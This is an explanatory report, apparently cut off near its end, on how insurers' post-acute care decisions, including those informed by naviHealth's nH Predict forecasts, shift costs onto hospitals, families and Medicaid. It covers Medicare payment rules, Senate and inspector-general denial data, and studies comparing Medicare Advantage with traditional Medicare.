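# How the costs of AI-driven decisions fall on third parties: insurers' algorithms, hospitals, families and Medicaid

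## Who pays when a patient leaves hospital, and what counts as a spillover

Health insurers in the United States use software, some of it built on machine learning, to help decide how much care they will pay for. Older people leaving hospital may need weeks of nursing and physical therapy before they can live at home again. When an insurer pays for fewer of those weeks, it saves money. If the patient has already recovered, nobody loses. But the decision may also impose costs on a hospital that has nowhere to send the patient, a daughter who misses work to stay home with her mother, or a state program that pays for nursing homes. Economists call such costs spillovers, or externalities. Tracing them requires knowing who pays for which day of care.

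Medicare is the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and other providers directly. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative, in which insurers receive a fixed sum per member and must cover the same basic benefits. By 2025 it enrolled 55 percent of the people eligible for it, according to *Estimated association between Medicare Advantage enrollment and hospitals’ and post-acute care providers’ finances* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. Medicaid is the joint federal and state program for people with low income, and the main public payer for long nursing home stays. People enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid are called dual-eligible.

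Software mostly affects decisions made at discharge. Some Medicare Advantage insurers hire a separate company to manage post-acute care (care after a hospital stay), and MedPAC notes that these companies may use algorithms when deciding whether to approve that care. One such algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient should stay in post-acute care.

### The hospital stay

If a widow of 82 with traditional Medicare breaks her hip at home and has surgery the next day, the hospital receives one payment for her whole stay. Medicare sorts stays into 772 groups by diagnosis and treatment, gives each group a weight based on how costly such patients usually are, and multiplies that weight by a base rate. The base rate for fiscal 2026 was $6,753 for operating costs plus $524 for capital, according to MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised 2025). A stay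 in a group with a weight of 2 would bring the hospital about $14,550, before adjustments for local wages and the type of hospital. Medicare has since raised inpatient rates by 2.3 percent for fiscal 2027 (Halleman, *Medicare finalizes 2.3% hospital inpatient pay raise for 2027*, 2026).

Within wide limits, that payment stays the same however long she stays in the hospital. Medicare pays extra only for extraordinarily costly stays. In this example, the hospital's costs would have to exceed roughly $55,000, and Medicare would then cover 80 percent of the excess. For certain diagnoses, Medicare also pays a reduced, daily amount if the hospital sends the patient to post-acute care at least a day sooner than is typical for her group. Between those limits, each additional day raises the hospital's costs but not its revenue. ACHI (2026), a health policy center in Arkansas, describes this as shifting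 the financial risk of long stays from Medicare to hospitals.

Since January 2026, hospitals in 188 markets have also carried some of the financial risk for care after discharge. For hip-fracture surgery and four other procedures, Medicare sets a target price that covers the hospital stay and the following 30 days, according to MedPAC's *Post-acute care* (2026). A hospital earns a bonus if spending is below the target and it scores well on quality, and it may owe Medicare money if spending exceeds the target. These rules apply only to traditional Medicare.

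If the widow belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, the plan's contract with the hospital sets the price and determines who bears the cost of a day spent waiting for a nursing bed. The hospital bears it if the plan pays by the case, and the plan bears it if it pays by the day.

Under traditional Medicare, she pays a deductible of $1,736 in 2026 and then nothing more for the first 60 days. The deductible rises to $1,776 in 2027, according to *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare.

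### Capitation and prior authorization

A Medicare Advantage plan receives a fixed sum for each member, called capitation, and keeps it however much care the member uses. The amount depends on the insurer's bid, which is its estimate of what it will cost to provide Medicare's benefits, including administration and profit. The government compares the bid with a benchmark, the most it will pay in that area. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Advantage (MA)*, a plan that bids below the benchmark receives its bid plus part of the difference, called a rebate. The plan must spend the rebate on extra benefits or lower premiums for its members.

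Once the year's payment is fixed, the plan saves the price of each nursing day it does not pay for, and it keeps that saving for the year. Over several years, part of the gain can pass to members and the government if lower costs lead the insurer to bid lower.

Plans decide which days of care to cover mainly through prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve care before it will pay. In traditional Medicare, the provider usually treats the patient first and then sends the bill, which a contractor may check later. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, explains that a patient who is refused coverage can pay for the care herself, go without it, or appeal, first to the plan and then to an independent reviewer that CMS hires. For the widow, the question of approval comes up at least twice, since plans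 may require it both to start a stay and to extend it.

Under rules in force since 2024, a plan may refuse covered post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. The plan may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established.

### The skilled nursing facility

After four days in hospital, the widow can stand with help but cannot climb her stairs. Her doctors recommend a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare will pay if she has spent at least three days in a row as an inpatient, enters the facility generally within 30 days of discharge, and needs skilled nursing or therapy every day. Time under observation in the hospital, even overnight, does not count toward the three days. Medicare's consumer guide *Skilled nursing facility care*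 lists these conditions and the daily charges that follow.

For the first 20 days she pays nothing beyond the hospital deductible. From day 21 through day 100 she pays $217 a day in 2026, and CMS has set the figure at $222 for 2027. From day 101 she pays everything. Someone who used all 100 days in 2026 would owe $17,360 in copayments, unless a supplemental insurer paid them. The state's Medicaid program pays them for some dual-eligible patients.

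The 100 days are a maximum, and coverage stops earlier if she no longer needs daily skilled care. Most patients leave long before the limit. According to MedPAC, the average stay in traditional Medicare in 2024 was 30.7 days, with an average payment of $20,970. Medicare Advantage plans have more latitude. They may waive the three-day hospital rule, and they may charge copayments during the first 20 days.

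Patients like her may instead go to an inpatient rehabilitation facility or receive home health care. Inpatient rehabilitation is more intensive, typically with three hours of therapy a day, and costs an average of $25,300 a stay in traditional Medicare. Home health care, with visiting nurses and therapists, costs $1,937 per 30-day period and has no copayment. The three settings treat overlapping types of patients, and for most conditions there are no agreed criteria for choosing between them. A payer can save thousands of dollars by moving a patient to the next less expensive setting.

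### Home, or a long stay

Suppose she goes home. Medicare's home health benefit covers part-time or intermittent skilled care for people who can leave the house only with considerable effort. It does not provide someone to help her to the bathroom at night. A relative may provide that care unpaid, she may hire an aide, or she may manage alone.

Suppose instead that she never regains enough strength to go home. She may stay in the same building, since 96 percent of skilled nursing facilities are also certified for Medicaid's long-term care, according to MedPAC's *Skilled nursing facility services* (2026), but the payer would change. Medicare does not pay for a nursing facility when the patient needs only custodial care, which is help with daily activities such as bathing, dressing and eating. She becomes responsible for the bill on the day her skilled need ends, or on day 101 if that comes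 first. The Idaho Department of Insurance (2025) advises families to count the 100 days themselves, because the facility does not have to give written notice that they are running out.

She now pays from her savings until she qualifies for Medicaid, a process called spend-down. States set the limits, and in many a single person may keep only about $2,000 in countable savings. A home is often exempt, subject to conditions, and a spouse still living there may keep more. Gifts she made in the previous five years can delay eligibility. Once she qualifies, she pays nearly all her monthly income to the facility, and Medicaid pays the rest of its rate. The federal government reimburses each state for at least half of what it spends on such care.

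Because of spend-down, Medicaid can end up paying for days that a plan stops covering. Suppose a plan stops paying for a patient's nursing home stay on day 20, when she would otherwise have been covered until day 50, and she stays in the same bed. She starts drawing on her savings a month earlier, so they run out a month earlier. If she stays long enough to exhaust them, she spends the same savings either way, and Medicaid pays for the extra month. If she leaves or dies before then, she or her heirs have paid for it.

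| One more day spent in | Traditional Medicare | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, within the usual limits | The hospital | The hospital if the plan pays by the case; the plan if it pays by the day |
| Skilled nursing facility, days 1–20 | Medicare | The plan, less any copayment |
| Skilled nursing facility, days 21–100 | Medicare, less $217 from the patient, a supplemental insurer or Medicaid | The plan, less any copayment |
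| Nursing home, custodial care only | The patient, then Medicaid | The patient, then Medicaid |
| Home | Medicare for skilled visits; the patient and family for the rest | The plan for skilled visits; the patient and family for the rest |

*Who bears the cost of an additional day of care, 2026.*

Each payer saves when it no longer has to cover a day of care. A hospital on a fixed payment benefits from freeing the bed sooner. A plan saves when a nursing stay is shorter or care moves to a cheaper setting. MedPAC points out that a plan can even gain from a longer hospital stay if that lets it avoid paying for a nursing facility altogether. The patient also has a financial reason to leave on day 20.

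The nursing facility has the opposite interest, because traditional Medicare pays it well for each day of a stay. MedPAC reports that freestanding facilities kept 24 percent of those payments as margin in 2024. Medicaid pays much less, and facilities use the surplus from short-stay Medicare patients to subsidize their long-stay residents, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. State Medicaid programs also save money whenever Medicare is paying. A facility can even gain by sending a long-stay Medicaid resident to hospital, since three days there can qualify her for a new Medicare-covered stay when she returns. Costs can therefore shift to Medicare as well as away from it.

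### Third parties, spillovers and two kinds of cost

A third party is anyone who bears a cost of a coverage decision, other than the insurer and the insured patient. One example is the hospital that houses the widow while her plan considers a request.

A spillover is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker and is not passed back to the decision-maker. If the daughter takes three weeks of unpaid leave because the plan ended the nursing stay, her lost wages are a spillover. A contract can remove a spillover. If the plan had agreed to pay the hospital for each day of waiting, the plan would have borne that cost itself. An early discharge that frees a bed for another patient creates a beneficial spillover. The widow's own pain or lost mobility is also a spillover, although she is not a third party.

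A transfer moves an existing bill to someone else. For example, Medicaid starts paying for nursing home days that the plan used to cover, while the bed and the nurse stay the same. A resource cost uses up extra labor, beds or health, such as a second operation for a patient who goes home too soon and falls. Adding up everybody's bills can count a transfer as a new loss.

"Cost shifting" has two meanings. Broadly, it is any movement of a cost from one payer to another, as in the Medicaid example. In hospital economics, it means that a hospital raises its private prices because another payer pays less, for instance by charging an employer's health plan more after Medicare cuts its rates. High private prices alone do not establish this, since the hospital might have charged them anyway. Whether hospitals actually recover their losses this way is an empirical question.

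### When a saving is a gain to society

An insurer's saving is a gain to society only if the patient did not need the care, or if whatever replaces it costs less, whoever pays. The replacement's cost has to include unpaid hours and any loss of health. Written out:

gain to society = resources the care would have used − resources its replacement uses − health lost

Suppose the plan has been paying about $680 a day for the widow's nursing stay, the average under traditional Medicare, and ends the stay ten days early. The plan saves $6,800. With a margin of 24 percent, the facility's costs for those days come to about $5,170, and the other $1,630 is a transfer from the facility to the plan. The resources saved may be worth less than $5,170, because the facility still has to pay for the building and the night staff after she leaves.

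If she had recovered and needs no further help, society gains up to $5,170. If she needs a month of home health care at $1,937 and 60 hours of her daughter's time, valued at $20 an hour, that care costs $3,137 and society still gains about $2,030. If she stays in the same bed at her own or Medicaid's expense, society gains nothing, though the plan still saves $6,800. If she falls and needs another hospital stay at $14,550, society is more than $9,000 worse off, not counting the injury.

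"Need" is the hardest part of the test to apply, because clinicians can read the same record and disagree. MedPAC cautions that lower use of post-acute care may reflect better management or may mean that patients are missing necessary care. The plan's incentives do not reliably keep it from cutting necessary care, because it bears only some of the costs of its mistakes. It has a reason to avoid discharges that lead to a second hospital stay, since it pays for most of that stay, but it pays nothing for the daughter's 60 hours or the Medicaid bed.

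## nH Predict: an insurer's forecast of how long a patient should stay

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, one of the companies that Medicare Advantage insurers hire to manage post-acute care. Most public knowledge of it comes from four investigations by Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. They found no published study of how accurate the forecasts are.

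The program existed before UnitedHealth Group owned it. Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, bought a small analytics firm for $6 million and renamed it naviHealth. The company offered to manage care for insurers' members for the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay and to share any savings with the insurers. Scully sold naviHealth in 2015 for $410 million, and in 2020 Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought it for $2.5 billion. UnitedHealth Group also owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, but naviHealth has continued to work for competitors such as Humana. By 2023 it served plans with more than 15 million members.

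### From patient data to a forecast

If the widow with the broken hip had belonged to one of these plans, a naviHealth employee would have run the program while she was still in hospital, to estimate what kind of care she would need next. A case manager would have run it again when she reached the nursing facility. The case manager types in the main diagnosis and other medical problems, then uses drop-down menus to answer questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether she can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help she needs getting to the toilet. The program also uses her age and living situation.

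It then searches a database of about six million past patients for similar people and, within minutes, produces a report of about six pages. The report includes scores for mobility and cognition, an estimate of the therapy she will need, a predicted length of stay and a target discharge date. When one case manager entered the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, the forecast was a stay of 17 days.

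naviHealth has not explained how the program decides that two patients are similar, or how it turns many past stays into one number. The company told Ross and Herman that the database covers other Medicare Advantage members, and declined to describe its sources further. That matters because a past stay does not measure how long someone needed care. A patient may have left on day 20 because she had recovered, because her copayments were about to begin or because her insurer had stopped paying. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told the reporters that the program therefore learns the inequalities of the existing system. If the database also takes in stays that naviHealth itself cut short, later forecasts will be shorter too.

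Even an accurate average stay would be too short for many patients. People with the same diagnosis and scores recover at different speeds, and some catch an infection after the forecast is made.

### From the forecast to the end of payment

A physician employed by naviHealth decided whether to end payment, after a case manager had reviewed the patient's progress. Case managers timed these reviews to fit the forecast. At each one, they gathered the medical records and either asked for more days or recommended a denial. According to a training document, they were to mention the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a later denial would not surprise the patient, and to raise it again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. A patient who was denied further coverage received a notice and could appeal to an outside contractor that Medicare hires. A patient who won could face a new review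 within days. One former case manager said a supervisor had told her to request updated records as soon as a patient won.

Former employees said the main change after Optum took over was the pressure on case managers. In 2022, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 3 percent of the days forecast. For 2023 the target was less than 1 percent. The 2023 target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the forecasts for ten patients added up to 100 days, the ten could stay no more than 101 days in total.

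The 1 percent limit leaves little room for chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of ten days. A case manager with 400 patients a year and an average forecast of 17 days would expect 6,800 patient-days. Chance would typically move that total by 200 days, or about 3 percent, so she would exceed the limit in more than a third of years even if she kept no one too long.

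naviHealth disputes what the target meant. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that it relied on company-wide data, was one of several measures and did not govern the care of any individual. UnitedHealth called it false that naviHealth uses the tool, or rewards employees for using it, to deny care. Another naviHealth spokesman, whom Jaffe (2023), in *Feds rein in use of predictive software that limits care*, quotes, called the forecasts "estimates only". He said the tool helps patients and facilities plan for discharge and does not decide coverage.

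The company's account and the employees' account can both be true. A physician may sign every denial and cite Medicare's criteria, while the forecast determines when the file reaches that physician and what the case manager recommends. If a patient's condition is open to interpretation, a review on day 17 can lead to a different result than a review on day 30.

In some cases, coverage ended close to the forecast date. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a forecast of 16.6 days in June 2019. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when, according to her medical notes, she could not dress or get to the bathroom without help. She used up her savings and enrolled in Medicaid before a judge found, more than a year later, that the plan owed her for over three weeks of care. Until then, she had borne part of the cost the plan had avoided. Ken Drost,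 87, had a forecast of 16 days after hip surgery, and the same insurer moved to end his coverage after 16 days. He stayed another week at a cost of $2,624, which the insurer agreed to pay just before his third appeal. Jaffe also describes Judith Sullivan, who could not climb the stairs to her front door when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. She stayed 18 more days, received a bill for $10,406, and lost before a judge.

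Reporters learned of these cases because the patients fought back, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often payment ends on the forecast date. But Walter's case shows that it could happen before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and at an insurer outside UnitedHealth's group.

Since January 2024, federal rules have required plans to base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances. CMS told Ross and Herman that plans may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must have a clinician reassess the patient first. The rules include no guidance on how to keep the forecast from influencing a clinician who has already seen it.

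### What the Senate investigators found

Insurers do not normally publish denial rates for post-acute care. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained them from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, and published them in a report in October 2024. The report's conclusions are those of the majority's staff, under Senator Richard Blumenthal, but the figures came from the companies. The rates cover requests for admission to a facility, which come before the decisions about length of stay described above.

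| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

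*Initial denials of requests for admission, from the Senate staff's data.*

UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials rose from roughly 22,000 in 2019 to 74,000 in 2022. The increase was barely visible in the published denial rate for all types of care, which rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, because post-acute requests are a small part of the total.

During those years UnitedHealthcare was also testing ways to automate its reviews. One model sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that needed a human reviewer. According to minutes from April 2021, initial testing had led to faster reviews and more denials. The company attributed the additional denials to reviewers finding evidence against approval that they had previously missed. A committee tentatively approved the model the following month. A second tool pointed reviewers to relevant passages in the medical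 record and saved six to ten minutes per case.

Neither tool was nH Predict. The staff did find a January 2022 presentation in which a naviHealth coordinator completes nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare replied that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. But two current or former employees told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used nH Predict to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

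The CVS documents contain more financial detail. In 2019 the company tested a model that predicted whether its reviewers would approve a request for inpatient care, so that it could automatically approve the likely ones. CVS counted an approval as a "mistake" if its staff thought the request should be denied. It tested two settings on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests. At a mistake rate of 1.5 percent, the model would have saved CVS a net $3.6 million, but at 2.1 percent CVS would have lost more than $400,000 because it would have paid for more care. The mistake rate for post-acute care was 5.2 percent, ten times the rate for acute hospital admissions. One presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of Medicare Advantage requests overall but only 2 percent of those for post-acute care.

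In the calculation the Senate subcommittee's staff describe, CVS weighed reviewers' time against the care it would have to pay for. The calculation left out the effects on hospitals that keep patients while they wait and on relatives who take them home. CVS did not use the model for decisions in the years the investigation covered, but it introduced a version in May 2023 for skilled nursing facilities only.

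An insurer might be cautious about automatic approval because denials save it far more money. In October 2022, CVS estimated that automating 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It calculated that 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. These figures cover all its lines of insurance. CVS also used an outside vendor's artificial intelligence system to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. It first projected savings of $10 to $15 million over three years, and within months raised the projection to $77.3 million. It dropped the system in 2023. All these savings figures are CVS's internal estimates, and they do not distinguish care that patients could do without from care that someone else then provided.

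### Denials since 2024

The inspector general of the federal health department, HHS OIG, has published newer figures for 19 Medicare Advantage companies. They had 29.3 million members, about 86 percent of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) reports that these companies denied 12 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024, with rates at individual companies ranging from 0.4 to 23 percent. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the companies reversed 95 percent of those.

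naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials when someone appealed. At UnitedHealth the figure was 99.7 percent, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. For the more expensive settings naviHealth's denial rates were much higher, at 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 73 percent for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat very sick patients for weeks. Appeals in those settings also succeeded less often. Across all the companies, insurers reversed 43 percent of appealed rehabilitation denials and 36 percent of appealed long-term acute care denials, as reported in HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests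 for Long-Term Acute Care*.

Insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11 percent of requests from everyone else. A resident who breaks a hip may need weeks of daily therapy, just like someone who lives at home. If her plan denies that care and she goes back to her old bed, the bill for her stay goes to whoever was paying before, often Medicaid.

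Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7 percent of prior authorization requests across all types of care in 2024, or 4.1 million, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent and Humana 5.8 percent, but Humana required approval more than twice as often. Multiplying the denial rate by the number of requests per member gives about 13 denials per 100 members at each company. A low denial rate can mean that an insurer is lenient, or that it requires approval for many services it rarely refuses.

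In 2025, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard prior authorization requests and 10 percent of urgent ones, and reversed 67 percent of the standard denials that patients or providers appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). UnitedHealth denied 17 percent of standard requests. KFF weighted the six-insurer averages by enrollment and left out smaller insurers, so the difference between 7.7 and 12 percent is not evidence that denials rose. Insurers did not have to publish the number of requests or the share of denials that people appealed.

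### What appeals reveal about errors

When few patients appeal, a high reversal rate is weak evidence that most denials are wrong. The Lokken lawsuit, a class action against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, alleges that 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed and that patients appeal only 0.2 percent of denials. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. The allegations are therefore consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all 99,800 unappealed denials were correct, to 99.98 percent, if all of them were wrong.

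In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of their appeals, then

lowest possible error rate = *a* × *r*

highest possible error rate = 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

The gap between the two is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher success rate moves the range up without narrowing it.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
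|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the Lokken lawsuit alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

*Possible error rates among denials, if every appeal reached the right result. The second row uses KFF's figures and counts partial reversals; the third uses HHS OIG's.*

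If the appeals reached the right result, insurers wrongly denied at least 380,000 requests across all plans in 2024, and at least one in six denials of skilled nursing admission was a mistake.

Even the minimum depends on why denials were reversed. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied, so the original decision may have been correct on the evidence available. An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid a dispute. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and Humana warned in a training presentation that losing there affects its star rating, the public score that helps people choose a plan. A reversal rate of 99.7 percent therefore doesn't show how closely a company reviews contested denials.

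The denials that people appeal are also not typical of the rest. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the unappealed denials more accurate. But appealing takes time and energy, and the sickest patients and those without family may be least able to do it. The appeals data don't show which effect is larger.

Narrowing the range of possible wrongful denial rates requires reviewing a sample of all denials, including those nobody contested. HHS OIG did this for requests from 2019 and concluded that 13 percent of the denied requests should have been approved, according to the Senate subcommittee's staff. Patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials that year and won more than 80 percent of their appeals, so the appeals data alone were consistent with any wrongful denial rate from about 6 to more than 98 percent. The 13 percent figure is near the bottom of that range,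 but the sample covered all types of care and predated the rise in UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials. The inspector general identified post-acute care as an area where wrongful denials were especially likely.

These rates measure decisions that human reviewers signed, mostly about whether care could begin, not the accuracy of nH Predict itself. Appeals against the ending of a stay, where the forecast matters most, go to Medicare's outside contractors. Those appeals rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022 across all Medicare Advantage plans, according to Ross and Herman. Without the number of stays that plans cut off, it is impossible to calculate even a range as wide as the one above for these appeals.

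### How much is due to the algorithm

Insurers had a reason to shorten nursing stays long before they had nH Predict. Medicare introduced capitation for private plans in 1985, and prior authorization spread through American health insurance in the same decade. Both would remain if naviHealth deleted the program. Medicare Advantage members have consistently used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare.

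The Senate figures fit several explanations. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing was highest in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care, and the staff note the timing. But the rate had already tripled between 2019 and 2020, before naviHealth took over. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS, which the staff describe as using other software, denied between 18 and 20 percent of skilled nursing requests every year, more than UnitedHealthcare did in any year, so an insurer can evidently have a high denial rate without nH Predict. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed how expensive those hospitals are, and the staff found no document linking the rise to software.

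If naviHealth had denied skilled nursing requests in 2024 at the same rate as insurers that reviewed requests themselves, it would have approved roughly a fifth of those it denied. The difference may be due to the plans that hire naviHealth or the patients they enroll. It is probably not due to nH Predict, if the employees are right that naviHealth stopped using it to screen admissions in 2023.

The case against the algorithm is stronger for length of stay, though it depends mostly on testimony. Former employees told Ross and Herman that the program was useful and that the harm came from how managers applied it. If they are right, the forecast gave managers a number for each patient against which they could judge an employee. Capitation rewards shorter stays in general, but it would not give a case manager in Georgia a target of day 17 for a particular man's departure. Optum executives reported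 in 2022 that naviHealth saved more than 20 percent per episode of care, but that figure covers the whole service, including its reviewers and its work with patients' families, and doesn't isolate the forecast's share.

naviHealth's own records could go a long way toward separating these causes. When the company tightened its target from 3 to 1 percent, the way plans were paid stayed the same, and so did their power to refuse care. If coverage began to end on the forecast date more often in 2023, among patients with similar conditions, the target would be the likely reason. Measuring this would require, for each patient, the forecast, the case manager's recommendation, the physician's decision and the date on which payment stopped. Lengths of stay at UnitedHealthcare before and after naviHealth took over in 2021, set against those at insurers that changed nothing that year, would show the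 effect of the whole service. To isolate the forecast, naviHealth could calculate it for every patient and show it to only some of the case managers, chosen at random. Outside clinicians who had not seen the forecast could then judge from the records whether each patient still met Medicare's criteria on the day coverage ended.

CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect some of this information, by plan and type of service, from prior authorization data, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027, according to KFF. HHS OIG has asked CMS to also collect a record of every request, including the contractor that handled it. Those records would allow naviHealth to be compared with other reviewers on similar patients, but they would have to include the forecast to separate nH Predict from the rest of naviHealth.

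## Studies that shortened nursing stays and looked for harm

Insurers have a strong answer to the charge that they push costs onto others. They argue that many of the nursing days they refuse to pay for don't help patients, so nobody has to replace them. Several research teams have tested this argument by checking whether patients fared worse when their stays were shorter for reasons unrelated to their health.

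### Why some nursing days may be unnecessary

Charlene Harrington, an expert on nursing home payment at the University of California, San Francisco, says in KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise* that facilities "want to keep people as long as possible", because length of stay and occupancy largely determine their profits.

Some facilities also take much longer than others to achieve the same result. *Producing Health* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2022) compared about 14,000 facilities using health data on some 6 million Medicare patients. A facility at the 90th percentile could discharge a patient in the same state of health about a week sooner than one at the 10th percentile, a difference of about a third of the median stay.

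That gap suggests that stays could be many days shorter, but an insurer can't safely shorten them just by paying for fewer days. If it stops paying a week early at a slow facility, the patient goes home before she reaches the state of health used in Einav and colleagues' comparison. To save the week without harming her, the insurer would have to send her to a faster facility or get the slow one to improve.

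For some patients, a nursing stay may do more harm than good. *Medicare Payment to Skilled Nursing Facilities*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, used traditional Medicare's three-day hospital rule, which makes patients who leave hospital after the cutoff more likely to go to a nursing facility. It found that a nursing stay increased readmissions among patients who had a knee or hip replaced, especially where local facilities were of low quality, but reduced them among patients with other illnesses. An insurer that sent more of the replacement patients straight home could save money and prevent some readmissions.

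### Medicare Advantage against traditional Medicare

*Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study in the insurers' favor. Comparing the two programs directly is misleading, because people choose which one to join and their health affects the choice. Roy and colleagues therefore used the growth of Medicare Advantage between 2015 and 2021. They looked for hospital patients in traditional Medicare in 2015 who resembled private plan members in 2021, and who would probably have belonged to a plan if they had fallen ill six years later. They measured how outcomes changed between these two groups, then subtracted the change among similar patients who were in traditional Medicare in both years. This removes trends that affected everyone, such as the general decline in nursing stays.

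The analysis covered almost 3.5 million hospital stays. Medicare Advantage was associated with 6.3 fewer days in a nursing facility, from a baseline average of 35.5, and 3.6 fewer days of home health care. In the 100 days after leaving hospital, readmissions were 1.5 percentage points lower, from a baseline of 24.5 percent, and deaths were 0.3 percentage points lower. Patients spent 1.9 more days outside hospitals and nursing facilities. Among nursing facility patients, the share who became more independent in activities such as bathing and dressing was 2.7 percentage points higher.

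Roy and colleagues counted nursing days from facilities' patient assessments, not from what insurers paid, so a patient who stayed on at her own expense would still have been counted. The six days therefore suggest that patients left sooner, not just that someone else started paying.

Tachibana (2025), in *Less Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Does Not Mean Worse Health*, a brief for Penn LDI, estimated what traditional Medicare could save with the same reduction:

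1.3 million patients a year × 6 days × $434 a day ≈ $3.4 billion a year

The $434 is a base rate, well below the roughly $680 a day that traditional Medicare paid on average in 2024. At $680, the same days would cost $5.3 billion. But copayments already cover part of the rate after day 20, so Medicare would not save the full amount. If facilities keep 24 percent of Medicare's payments as margin, about $800 million of the $3.4 billion is a transfer from facilities to Medicare rather than a gain to society. The estimate also omits the cost of any care that relatives provide instead, although, according to the brief, financial incentives to cut post-acute care shift work to them.

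The matching in this study was imperfect. In the group that represented Medicare Advantage, 44 percent of the 2015 patients were also enrolled in Medicaid, compared with 21 percent of the 2021 patients. If the earlier patients were poorer and sicker, outcomes would have appeared to improve even if the plans had no effect. Roy and colleagues adjusted for these differences, which reduced the estimated drop in readmissions from 2.5 points to 1.5. Unmeasured differences might account for some of the rest, but they would have to be large to hide a serious average harm. The results were also similar when the researchers replaced 2021 with 2019 to avoid the pandemic.

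Two other studies had similar results. *Post-SNF Outcomes and Cost Comparison* (2021) compared about 56,000 members of one large Medicare Advantage insurer with 68,000 people in traditional Medicare. The insurer's members spent an average of 19 days in a nursing facility, compared with 30 for the traditional Medicare group. Over the next 180 days, their adjusted odds of a hospital stay were 22 percent lower, and their medical costs were 24 percent lower. However, the study excluded anyone who died or entered hospice within 30 days of leaving the nursing facility, when the worst effects of a premature discharge would probably appear. The researchers checked the excluded patients and found fewer early deaths among the insurer's members, but those members were also younger, with a median age of 77 compared with 81.

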